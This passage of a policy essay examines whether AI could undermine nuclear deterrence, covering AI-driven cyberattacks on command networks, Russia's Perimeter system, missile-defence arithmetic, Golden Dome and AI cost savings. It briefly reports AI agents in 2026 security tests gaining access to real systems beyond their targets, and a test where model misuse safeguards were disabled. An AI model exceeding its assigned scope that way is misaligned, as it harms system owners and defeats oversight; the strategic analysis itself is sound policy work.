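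AISI's test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had turned off some of Windows's built-in defences because they did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, but this matters less here, because a government with its own model could do the same.

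Defenders who respond to an attack can make a large difference. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports on simulated attacks on two organisations by human hackers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The hackers got into both. The water facility quickly detected and isolated them, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts.

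### From a company network to a nuclear one

Some of what the models did would carry over to a military target. They did original research to find a way through a network that specialists had designed and reviewed. Zero Energy also ran on its own machines, with no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today but probably closer to a military network. Winter-Levy thinks that nuclear command systems almost certainly contain flaws, and it would be odd if networks so large and old did not.

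But the models began with a connection to the network, and an attacker may not have one. If a network has no outside link, somebody has to get hardware, software or a person inside before an AI system can do anything. Analogue equipment has no software to exploit. Zero Energy ran Windows, which has extensive public documentation, whereas military systems may use specialised software that a model has never encountered. A model that can do its own research could still work out some of it once it had a copy.

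Breaking into one network is also a much smaller task than disabling a whole command system. The models had to take control of one set of computers, at any time and by any route. Someone attacking a nuclear command system would have to disable several different networks at a chosen moment and keep them disabled while their operators tried to restore them.

The test was too small to show that a model is reliable enough to disable nuclear command and control. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A model that succeeds 95 per cent of the time would have a 54 per cent chance of doing so. If an attacker had to break ten separate networks, with a 95 per cent chance of breaking each, it would have a 60 per cent chance of breaking them all, the same as in the example of ten submarines.

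Fifteen hours is fast for a break-in, but it is about 30 times as long as an intercontinental missile's flight. The attacker would therefore have to break in before launching anything, then wait inside the network undetected.

### Staying hidden, and testing the attack

The longer an intruder stays in a network, the more chances the network's owner has to detect the intrusion. Even an owner who notices nothing may lock the intruder out by replacing a computer or updating a program. Suppose an attacker has access to ten networks and a 2 per cent chance each month of losing access to each. The chance of still having access to all ten after a year is about 9 per cent. AI could reduce this problem by breaking in quickly when access is needed. But the attacker would then be breaking in during a crisis, when the other side's operators are most alert.

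If the adversary discovers the intrusion, the attacker could provoke a strike as well as lose its opportunity. A government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network can't easily tell whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare an attack. Winter-Levy warns that anything resembling a cyberattack on these systems could lead to escalation. The victim might disperse its forces or fire while its communications still worked.

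AI agents could also cause such an incident by accident. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gained access to real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. None of this involved nuclear systems, but a government would have to consider what an agent might do beyond its assigned target.

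The attacker also has no safe way to find out whether its attack would work. A trial on the real network could look like the opening of a first strike, and it would show the defender what to fix. The attacker could instead build a copy to test on, but Winter-Levy notes that a copy is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the original, and states keep the details of these networks secret.

AI could help an attacker build a better copy of the adversary's command system from stolen documents and intercepted signals, and could run an attack against it thousands of times. This would reveal mistakes in the attack but not in the copy. If the real system has a backup radio that the attacker doesn't know about, the real attack may fail even if every simulated one succeeds. Test flights give a missile's owner at least some evidence from the real weapon, but the most important evidence about a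 cyberattack on nuclear command would come only during the war.

### AI on the defenders' side

A state can use the same AI models to search its own systems for flaws. Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November 2026 that AI lets people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. He gave the example of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, whose developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne still expected attacks to rise sharply, because AI lets attackers exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale.

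Horne's colleague Dave Chismon argued in September 2026 that attackers have the advantage for now because defenders can't yet use AI as freely. This seems likely to be especially true of nuclear command. Its operators adopt new technology slowly, as Boulanin noted, and they have good reason not to let an AI agent change a network that carries launch orders. They would also want to test every repair thoroughly, which leaves known flaws open for longer.

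Nuclear operators have an advantage over foreign attackers that most companies lack, because the attackers may never have seen their software. The operators can give an AI model the source code and network plans, build an exact copy of the system and attack it as often as they like. They also don't have to fix every flaw, provided that at least one way of sending the order to retaliate keeps working. It is therefore hard to infer from the state of commercial cybersecurity whether AI favours the attacker or the defender of these systems. A state that neglected to test its own systems could be seriously vulnerable without knowing it.

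### Retaliating after the leadership is lost

Even disabling the entire command network may not prevent retaliation, because some states have arranged for retaliation to go ahead without their leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a letter of last resort, which contains the prime minister's instructions for what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The commander opens the letter only after judging that this has happened.

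These letters make it dangerous to cut off a British submarine's communications. Losing contact with London would not by itself justify opening the letter, but it is one of the signs a commander would look for. An attacker that destroyed the government and jammed every radio link might therefore provoke the retaliation it was trying to prevent. The letter may not order a launch, but the attacker cannot know what its instructions are.

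The Soviet Union built a more elaborate arrangement called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Western writers often call it "Dead Hand". ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) describes how it worked, drawing on the journalist Nicholas Thompson's interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped to build it:

1. Officials switched the system on during a crisis.
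2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still reach the political and military leaders.
4. If it could not, authority to launch passed to officers in a deep bunker.

The officers could then fire command missiles, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to whatever weapons had survived.

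In this account, people made the final decision. David Hoffman, who wrote a book about the system, called the officers a "human firewall" and said that Soviet leaders had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. He also reported that some experts thought the officers would deliberate, while others thought that soldiers drilled to follow orders would fire without hesitation.

Former Soviet officials have contradicted one another about how automated the system was. BDM, an American defence contractor, interviewed several of them in the early 1990s for a study described in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, described a system that would launch all missiles automatically once sensors detected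 an attack. Andrian Danilevich, a former adviser on military doctrine, said the Soviet Union had considered automatic triggers and found them too dangerous. Vitaly Katayev, an arms specialist in the Communist Party's central committee, said the system was operational by the early 1980s but that somebody had to activate it in a crisis. Of these accounts, Katayev's is closest to that of Yarynich, who had worked on the system directly.

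The word "automated" causes part of the confusion. RAND, an American research organisation, calls Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. That description would fit even if officers in a bunker had to approve the launch. RAND also treats Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three possible routes to accidental nuclear war. Hoffman and the nuclear researcher Bruce Blair instead emphasised that Perimeter could reduce the risk of accidental war, because a leader who was unsure about a warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real.

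Perimeter almost certainly still operates. In September 2026 journalists from three outlets published an investigation of Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals that contains a command centre linked to the system. They found that Russia had greatly expanded and modernised the site, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026). *Russia Has Modernised the Perimeter Retaliatory Nuclear Strike System* (Yesina, 2026), a Russian newspaper article, cites procurement records that show large deliveries of building materials between 2018 and 2024. The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis, quoted in the same article, thought the work reflected Russian concern about growing American capabilities.

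In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) objected to reports that Russia had "reactivated" Perimeter, because Russia had never turned it off. Podvig sees the upgrade as normal maintenance and Perimeter as part of a wider approach. Since the early 1970s, Soviet and then Russian forces have planned mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate, using reserve command posts and several kinds of communication. When sensors detect an attack, leaders can issue a preliminary command that prepares the system for retaliation before any warhead lands. Blair, by contrast, thought that both Russia and the United States still planned to launch on warning. If Podvig is right, delaying Russia's response by ten or twenty minutes would gain an attacker less than the arithmetic for silos implies, because Russia built its command system to work even after that delay.

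It is less certain whether the upgraded system still needs a human decision. In *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, Khodorkovsky (2026) reports that, according to one of Perimeter's developers, the system can now proceed without a human decision once it has been activated in a particular mode. This is one person's claim, reported second-hand by a prominent opponent of the Russian government. Podvig found nothing to suggest that the upgrade had changed the basic principles of Russian command and control.

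In either case, an attacker who destroyed Moscow and killed Russia's leaders would still have to disable Perimeter by attacking its sensors, its bunker or its command missiles. The Soviet Union kept the system secret because it feared that the United States would try to disable it.

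## Intercepting the missiles that survive

If surviving crews receive an order to launch, the attacker can still try to intercept their missiles. No country has a defence that could stop Russia's whole arsenal, but a state that struck first would only have to stop the missiles its strike had missed. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, treats a perfect first strike as unlikely and a complete defence as impossibly expensive, but finds it plausible that an imperfect strike and a partial defence could succeed together.

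### How many warheads get through

If N warheads survive the strike and the defence has a probability p of intercepting each, N × (1 − p) arrive on average. The chance that none arrives is p^N, provided the outcomes are independent. With 20 surviving warheads and p at 80 per cent, four arrive on average, and the chance that none arrives is about 1 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 20, p would have to be 99.5 per cent.

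Two independent attempts at each warhead would raise p from 80 to 96 per cent.

| Surviving warheads | Average arriving if p is 80% | Chance that none arrives | Average arriving if p is 96% | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.04 | 96% |
| 5 | 1 | 33% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 20 | 4 | 1% | 0.8 | 44% |
| 40 (one British submarine) | 8 | 0.01% | 1.6 | 20% |
| 90 (an average American submarine) | 18 | Practically zero | 3.6 | 3% |

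If the defence has an 80 per cent chance of intercepting each warhead, it will probably stop them all only if three or fewer survive the strike. At 96 per cent, the limit is 16. Missile defence could therefore matter a great deal to an attacker whose strike had left only a few warheads, but it would not protect an attacker who had missed a submarine.

Even 80 per cent may be optimistic. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), an American Physical Society study co-chaired by the missile defence specialist Laura Grego, looks at Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024. Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles, and roughly half failed on their own. Israeli and American defences seem to have intercepted 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. Those missiles travelled at about 3 kilometres per second, while the warhead of an intercontinental missile travels at more than 7. *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment*,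 from Grego's organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, also rejects Israel's record as evidence that a national defence would work.

The physicists asked whether the United States could stop a single North Korean intercontinental missile, or ten fired together. After considering each of the three phases of a missile's flight, they concluded that US defences have little ability to do this and probably won't have much more within 15 years.

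### While the engines are burning

During the boost phase, infrared satellites can detect a missile's bright exhaust within a minute of launch. A hit at this point stops the missile before it can release any warheads or decoys. But the phase lasts only three to five minutes, and solid-fuelled missiles usually burn out sooner than liquid-fuelled ones. North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds and its solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 for about 170.

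If North Korea fired a Hwasong-18 at Boston, sensors would need about 30 seconds to detect it, and it would take another 15 to calculate where to aim an interceptor. To protect Boston, the interceptor would have to reach the missile within 145 seconds of the missile's launch, which leaves 100 seconds for the interceptor's flight. Even with a top speed of 5 kilometres per second, it would cover less than 500 kilometres in that time. The physicists assumed the missile was launched from near the Chinese border, and they found no site outside China and Russia from which such an interceptor could arrive in time. Many Chinese and Russian missiles are based much further inland.

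Interceptors in orbit could avoid this problem, but they circle the earth, so most are out of range at any moment. The American Physical Society estimated how many the United States would need for at least one to be in range of each missile.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire at once | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
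| 4 Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

This is the source of a claim in *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy one Hwasong-18. A reliable defence would need many more, because the estimate of 1,600 assumes that the interceptors fire almost automatically, that every one works and that North Korea uses no countermeasures. Those 1,600 interceptors would also leave Alaska and the northern parts of the continental United States undefended.

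A simplified calculation shows why a faster-burning missile requires so many more interceptors. The study assumed interceptors that accelerate at 10 g to a speed of 4 kilometres per second. In t seconds, such an interceptor travels about

d = 4t − 80

kilometres, where the 80 accounts for the time it takes to get up to speed. Against a Hwasong-15 it has 220 seconds and can travel about 800 kilometres. Against a Hwasong-18 it has 120 seconds and can travel about 400. Halving the distance cuts the area that each interceptor can cover to a quarter, so the defence needs four times as many.

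The physicists mention machine learning once, as something that might speed up the estimate of a missile's path and the decision to fire. As a rough estimate from the same formula, if AI cut the 15 seconds of aiming to zero, the defender would need about 1,200 interceptors instead of 1,600. But a missile that burned out 15 seconds sooner would cancel this gain.

Firing automatically, without the 30 seconds of decision time, would save much more, about 2,000 interceptors against one Hwasong-18. This would be reckless in peacetime because the system might attack a rocket carrying a satellite. But a state that had just launched a first strike would expect retaliation and could accept that risk.

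The first strike could also make interception easier by damaging the victim's communications. Other interceptors move into place about 200 seconds after the first ones fire, so the defence can treat missiles launched at longer intervals as separate attacks. The 16,000 interceptors in the table are for ten Hwasong-18s launched together from one area. If the surviving crews couldn't coordinate and fired one at a time, a much smaller constellation might be enough.

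### The long flight through space

Once its engines stop, the missile releases its warheads, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the only system the United States has deployed to protect its whole territory, works in this midcourse phase. It has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California. Satellites and radars detect the launch and track the objects the missile releases. Each interceptor then carries a "kill vehicle" into space to destroy its target by colliding with it.

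The hardest part is deciding which object to hit. Without air resistance, a foil balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An adversary can make balloons that look like warheads, put the warhead inside a balloon, or release many objects that all look different. The kill vehicle's own sensor detects these objects only about a minute before impact, as points of light, and can't make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

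The defence would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead, so its 44 interceptors are enough for about ten objects. A single warhead with nine convincing decoys could use them all up.

An adversary could also blind the radars. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres across, making it hard for radars to track anything behind it. An adversary with 20 surviving warheads might use one this way to help the other 19 get through.

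AI could help most by sorting warheads from decoys. It could combine radar and infrared measurements to look for small differences in how objects wobble or cool. Suppose 20 surviving warheads travel with 180 decoys, and software correctly identifies 95 per cent of each. It would flag 19 warheads, along with nine decoys it mistook for warheads. Firing four interceptors at each flagged object would take 112 interceptors, compared with 800 if the defence fired four at every object. However, the defence would not fire at the warhead that the software missed.

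AI could also assign interceptors more efficiently. The defence can save interceptors by firing one at each warhead, checking whether it hit, and firing again only if it missed. Against 20 warheads, with an 80 per cent chance of success per shot, this would use an average of 24 interceptors, while firing two at every warhead would use 40 for the same result. But the defence has to know whether it destroyed a warhead. The US satellite sensors used for this detect the flash of a collision, and were not designed to tell a warhead from a decoy. The United States has also never tested this method of firing with its midcourse system.

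The tests so far don't show how well the system would work in a war. Its interceptors have destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, or 55 per cent. If each interceptor had an independent 55 per cent chance of hitting, firing four at a missile would raise the chance of at least one hit to 96 per cent. But a design fault or a convincing decoy could make all four miss. In every successful test, the planners chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. No test has involved several missiles attacking at once. The Pentagon's testing office nevertheless credits the system with being able to stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. That might be enough after a nearly perfect strike on North Korea, but Russia and China have spent decades developing better countermeasures.

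### The last minute

In the terminal phase, a warhead re-enters the atmosphere about 100 kilometres up and reaches its target in less than a minute. Air resistance slows light decoys more than warheads, but this makes them easy to tell apart only in about the last ten seconds. An interceptor averaging 3 kilometres per second could travel 30 kilometres in that time, so a defence that waited until then to launch could protect only a small area around each site.

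Radars have to track the warhead as it descends, and nearby nuclear explosions can blind them. A manoeuvring warhead can also dodge the interceptor. AI could predict such manoeuvres and guide interceptors more quickly, but one site still couldn't protect distant cities. Terminal defences are therefore better suited to protecting a command post or a missile base than a whole country.

### Why data on decoys are scarce

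Software that learns to recognise decoys needs examples of them, most of which the adversary controls. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that rivals have every incentive to hide such data and could plant false patterns in their missile tests to mislead any AI trained on them.

For example, a country could test decoys that wobble more than its real warheads. An American system trained on observations of these tests would learn to ignore objects that wobble. In a war, the country could make its warheads wobble and its decoys fly steadily, so that the system ignored the warheads and attacked the decoys. Engineers could guard against this by training the software on a wide range of behaviour, but it would then have fewer ways to tell warheads from decoys.

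Some countermeasures may not need flight tests. According to the American Physical Society, a country might be able to use ground facilities to test balloons that hide a warhead, and nobody else could observe those tests. Decoys that imitate a warhead are more likely to need flight tests to show that they work, so a country that never tested them in flight couldn't fully trust them.

The United States can also build decoys and simulate others, and AI could generate millions of simulated examples. But software trained on these would learn only about decoys that American engineers had thought of, and a rival may have built different ones. The American tests offer little help because their decoys were deliberately made much brighter or dimmer than the warhead.

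### Golden Dome

The United States is now trying to build a much larger defence. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a system, later known as Golden Dome, to defend against missile attacks of every kind, including those from Russia and China. In May 2025 he said it would cost $175 billion and be ready within three years.

Official cost estimates now differ widely. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) puts the cost of building and running a system broadly matching the order at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years. The two estimates cover different things. The budget office described its design as "one illustrative approach", according to the Associated Press (2026), because the government had not published a detailed plan. The Pentagon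 has refused the office's requests for briefings.

In the budget office's design, space-based interceptors are the largest cost. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the design also includes about half a dozen radar and missile sites to stop intercontinental missiles, and 35 regional sites against hypersonic and cruise missiles. Even with all of these, Russia or China could overwhelm the system, and some missiles would hit their targets. That conclusion applies to a full-scale attack, so it leaves open whether the system could stop the missiles that survived an American first strike.

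Guetlein's plan is more modest than Trump's order. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the programme's priority is to stop a surprise attack on US leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". The first stage would connect existing defences by 2028, and the second would add new technologies by 2035.

The space-based interceptors are still at an early stage. By August 2026, twelve contractors had passed ground tests of components such as propulsion systems. In 2027 they are due to begin flight tests that require sending an interceptor to a chosen point in space, which is much easier than hitting a missile while its engines are burning.

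The programme's funding is also in doubt. Congress provided about $24 billion for missile defence in a special budget bill in 2025, including $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors. The administration wanted to use another such bill for most of Golden Dome's 2027 funding, but the Senate's Republican leader said in September that it was unlikely to pass. Guetlein had warned in August that the effort would probably end without additional funding (Aviation Week, *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*, 2026). In November, a draft bill from Senate appropriators sharply cut a $17 billion request for the programme (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026).

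### What it costs to stop one more missile

The cost-exchange ratio is how much one side must spend to offset each extra dollar the other spends. In missile defence, it has strongly favoured the side adding missiles. The American Physical Society estimates that a rival could add one missile to a salvo for about $20 million, and the United States would have to spend roughly 1,000 times as much on space-based interceptors to stop it.

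The study's other figures give a slightly lower ratio. Stopping ten Hwasong-15s takes 5,500 interceptors, or 550 per missile, at a total cost of $100–180 billion. Each added missile therefore costs the defence $10–18 billion, or 500 to 900 times what the rival spends on it.

Spaceflight has become much cheaper since the cost data behind this estimate were collected. SpaceX's Starlink satellites cost about $3 million per tonne to build and launch. At that price, the 550 interceptors and their orbiting platforms, which weigh about 330 tonnes, would cost about $1 billion, and the ratio would still be 50 to 1. Interceptors are also likely to cost more per tonne than communications satellites. *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) reports that interceptors account for most of the expense, so cheaper rockets alone would not solve the problem.

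Decoys make the ratio even worse in the midcourse phase. Current American interceptors cost about $70 million each, so firing four at a foil decoy balloon would cost about $280 million. Their replacements will cost the Pentagon more than half a billion dollars each.

A first strike would make it more expensive for a rival to add missiles that survive. If the attacker can destroy 90 per cent of the rival's missiles before launch, the rival has to build ten for each additional one that survives. The cost of adding a surviving missile rises from $20 million to $200 million, and the 50 to 1 ratio falls to 5 to 1. Whether AI could reverse the ratio therefore depends on both how well the first strike works and how cheaply AI could help to produce interceptors. But the rival could instead spend the money on submarines or better decoys, which might cost less than building ten missiles in silos for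 each one that survives.

### Better radars and a wider defence

Press is more impressed by recent progress. The US Navy's new SPY-6 radar is about 35 times as sensitive as its predecessor. A radar's echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, so the new radar can detect the same object at about 2.4 times the range (the fourth root of 35) and search about six times the area.

Seeing warheads earlier lets interceptors launch earlier and travel further, so each ship can protect a larger area and may have time for a second shot. Press argues that a few ships could protect a region the size of the United States. Press thinks this defence could "mop up" the few weapons left after a disarming strike, but doesn't expect it to be impenetrable.

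Sea-based interceptors have destroyed an intercontinental-range target once, in a 2020 test near Hawaii under favourable conditions. The American Physical Society notes that the ship had to move to a better position first, and that decoys would fool these interceptors as they do the ones in Alaska. A more sensitive radar can detect a balloon from further away without revealing what is inside it. Press mentions possible progress in using small variations in the signals objects return to distinguish those of different mass. This could make a large difference if it worked against realistic decoys.

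Press and the physicists disagree less than they seem to, because the physicists studied a North Korean force that had not already suffered a first strike. They also point out that the United States planned to have far more interceptors than there were Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike. That comparison predates much of China's recent nuclear expansion, but it explains why a defence that is weak against a full attack can still alarm a state with a small arsenal.

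### Delivery that avoids missile defences

A state that doubts its missiles would get through can deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. The best-known example, Russia's Poseidon torpedo, travels under water, so radars and interceptors built to stop ballistic missiles are useless against it. Winter-Levy says it can supposedly travel thousands of miles. At 100 km/h, an 8,000-kilometre journey would take more than three days, but retaliation doesn't have to be fast to deter an attack.

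Poseidon can attack ports and coastal cities but can't reach targets far inland. It can avoid missile defences, but like any other weapon it has to survive the first strike, and the attacker could destroy it in port. If it survived, the attacker could try to detect it with undersea sensors as it approached the coast.

Russia is also developing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a very long range. Cruise missiles fly through the atmosphere, where interceptors designed to work in space can't reach them, though the regional sites in the budget office's design might stop some of them. In 2021 China reportedly tested a glide vehicle that travelled part of the way in orbit, which would let it approach from an unexpected direction. A state could also fire short-range missiles from ships near an enemy's coast, leaving the enemy very little time to respond.

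The simplest way to get past missile defenses might be to smuggle a nuclear weapon into the enemy's territory before a war. Winter-Levy compares this to Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian bombers, which used drones secretly brought deep into Russia. A hidden bomb would survive any strike on missile bases, and no interceptor could stop it. But its owner would have to keep it secret and working for years, trust the people guarding it, and find a way to send them orders after an attack. If the other side discovered the bomb, it might conclude that the owner was preparing a first strike of its own.

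## Whether a large AI lead could outrun the defender

Many of the obstacles to a disarming strike depend on the defender having time to respond. Submarine crews can deploy decoys, launcher crews can change how they move and governments can build more missiles, but they have to do so before the attacker is ready to strike. A state whose AI was far ahead of its rival's might be ready before the rival had taken these steps.

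Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the outcome will probably depend on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. If the threatened state is slower, a window of vulnerability opens. Suppose the attacker takes a years to build a new system, the defender notices n years after the work starts, and the defender then takes d years to respond. The window lasts

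W = n + d − a

years. If W is zero or negative, there is no window.

Pimpale estimates that, for submarine detection, a is two to four years and d, the time a rival would need to build new submarines, is five to seven years. If the rival noticed immediately and had no other response, the window would last one to five years. If it instead noticed after a year and could build decoys in another year, the decoys would be ready in time.

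AI could widen the window by speeding up the attacker's work or helping to hide it, but it could also narrow the window by speeding up the defender's response. The attacker's AI lead over the defender therefore matters more here than how good AI is in absolute terms.

### Pimpale's argument about costs

The most detailed case that an AI lead could open such a window comes from Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. It has five steps:

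1. A disarming strike is physically possible, but the satellites, drones and interceptors it requires have always cost too much.
2. Much of their cost pays for intellectual labour, such as engineering, contracts and compliance.
3. By the mid-2030s AI could do most of this labour and make military hardware about ten times cheaper.
4. A state with much better AI would get these savings and its rival would not.
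5. The leading state could then add satellites and interceptors for less than its rival would have to spend to counter them.

Pimpale illustrates this with the cost-exchange ratio. Suppose a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. Each dollar spent on missiles then forces the other side to spend ten dollars on defence. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the other side would need to spend only ten cents.

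Pimpale's evidence comes from the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration, sales and legal work take another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent pays for production and launches, including materials and factory labour.

Some of that remainder is intellectual labour too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference covers the cost of design and testing, which the maker has to recover from few sales. Pimpale expects even larger savings on military products, because they involve more paperwork and their engineers need security clearances. An AI system would need clearance only once, however many copies the contractor ran.

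### How far costs could fall

The shares add up to 100 per cent, so research and office work account for about 49 per cent of spending at one company and 69 per cent at the other. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. The table applies these savings to Pimpale's $10 million interceptor, assuming that one interceptor stops one $1 million missile.

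| Share of the cost that AI removes | New price of the interceptor | Defence spending per dollar spent on missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | $5.1 million | $5.10 |
| 69% | $3.1 million | $3.10 |
| 90% | $1 million | $1.00 |
| 99% | $100,000 | $0.10 |

The tenfold saving that Pimpale predicts would only bring the two sides level. The $100,000 interceptor requires a hundredfold saving, so AI would have to remove nearly all the cost of materials and factory work as well.

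Mass production also weakens the argument, because a state pays for a design only once. If an interceptor costs $10 billion to design, the design adds about $230 million to the price of each one when the government buys 44, but only $100,000 when it buys 100,000. Automating research would save the most on equipment that a state builds in small numbers, but an attacker would need huge numbers of interceptors, so production costs would matter more than design costs.

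Pimpale also cites a 2021 index by the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues, which puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI. That ranking is weak evidence of how much AI would lower prices, because real estate scores about the same and AI can't make land ten times cheaper.

Pimpale's estimates suggest that silo costs would limit how much AI could save on ground-based interceptors. Each American interceptor now costs $70 million and sits in a silo that costs about $21 million. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the interceptor's price to about $3 million but would barely reduce the cost of the silo, which takes mostly concrete and manual labour. The total would fall from $91 million to $24 million, which is less than a fourfold saving. If ten interceptors could share a site that cost no more than one silo, the total would be about $5 million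 each.

Pimpale estimates that 100,000 orbital interceptors might cost $20 billion, half to build and half to launch. Launching 100,000 one-tonne interceptors would cost $160 billion at today's price of about $1,600 a kilogram, but Pimpale assumes that SpaceX's reusable Starship rocket will cut the price to $100 a kilogram. The interceptors themselves would cost $88–147 billion at the price the US government estimated for a similar system in 1988, adjusted for inflation. More than half of the total saving therefore comes from cheaper launches, which the United States might get with or without better AI.

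The final figure comes to $200,000 per interceptor in orbit. The American Physical Society's estimate for its own design implies $18–33 million, around a hundred times as much. Pimpale makes a good case that the present price is inflated, but reaching $200,000 depends on cheap launches, mass production and automated engineering all succeeding.

However, the ratio could start lower than 10 to 1. The earlier estimate was 5 to 1 for cheap interceptors combined with a first strike that destroyed 90 per cent of the rival's missiles. A tenfold saving would cut the attacker's cost from $5 to 50 cents for every $1 the rival spends. This makes Pimpale's conclusion more plausible for an attacker that already has an effective first strike than the interceptor example alone would suggest.

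### What automation leaves slow

Besides money, the time needed for construction and testing limits how much AI could speed up a weapons programme. Suppose a programme needs six years of design and paperwork, then four years of construction and testing. If AI did the first part ten times as fast, the programme would take 4.6 years instead of ten. Even if AI did that part instantly, the programme would still take four years. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took.

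Factories would be another constraint. Pimpale allows three to five years to build an effective missile defence. Finishing 100,000 interceptors in that time would mean making 55 to 91 a day and launching a rocket roughly every day or two, if each rocket carried 100 tonnes. By comparison, about 10,000 Starlink satellites are in orbit today. Much of the knowledge needed to make complicated hardware reliably is held by workers and has never been written down, so Pimpale doubts that AI could easily replace it.

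The evidence so far is consistent with software advancing much faster than hardware. Pimpale expected AI to complete multi-day software tasks on its own by the early 2030s. AISI's cyber tests, in which models worked unaided for up to 43 hours, suggest that this forecast was too cautious. American military hardware still follows a slower timetable. The United States expects to launch the first satellite in a new radar constellation in 2028, and the second stage of Golden Dome is due by 2035. These programmes are weak evidence about what AI could eventually do, because managers planned them before the latest models existed and they depend on Congress for money. But they do show that having the best AI doesn't automatically give a country faster weapons programmes.

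An attacker would also have to make the new systems work together. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) argue in the Foreign Affairs essay *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* that armed forces absorb technology slowly because they have to integrate it into large bureaucracies, change their plans and train people to use it. For a disarming strike, they would also have to rehearse thousands of steps without alarming the target, which might strike first.

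### How quickly a defender can respond

Slow institutions could also delay the defender, so bureaucracy protects the defender only if it slows the attacker more. The Soviet Union took years to make its submarines quieter and move them to safer waters, and Winter-Levy accepts that states may adapt at different speeds.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani give a better reason to expect this. Many countermeasures, such as netting, decoys and radio silence, are cheap and don't require advanced AI. The attacker needs a new and complicated system to work almost perfectly, while the defender only has to create enough doubt to deter an attack. Winter-Levy also expects nuclear powers to be vigilant, because few things matter more to them than being able to retaliate.

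Lin (2025) notes in *More Data Is Not the Answer* that when radar made bombers easier to find, their crews flew lower, jammed the radars and dropped chaff (strips that reflect radar waves). When missile defences appeared, states put several warheads and decoys on each missile. Lin thinks it absurd to expect a nuclear power to do nothing while a rival learns to find its submarines or launchers.

Pimpale agrees that defenders would respond, and that keeping the ability to retaliate is usually easier than taking it away. But he thinks an attacker with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent the next. His argument is most convincing for countermeasures that only confuse software. If a new kind of netting fools an image-recognition program, engineers might collect pictures of it and retrain the program within days. But they can't retrain it to see into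 a tunnel or under polar ice. To overcome those protections, the attacker would have to build and deploy a new kind of sensor.

A defender can also expand its arsenal with technology it already has. Pimpale thinks this would work in the short term, because building more warheads and missiles is fairly straightforward even for a country without strong AI. This buildup would become harder to sustain if the other side's costs kept falling.

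### Whether AI helps hiders more than seekers

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, takes the case for the defender further in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. He argues that AI can't be relied on to give an attacker a complete picture of an enemy's forces, however powerful computers become.

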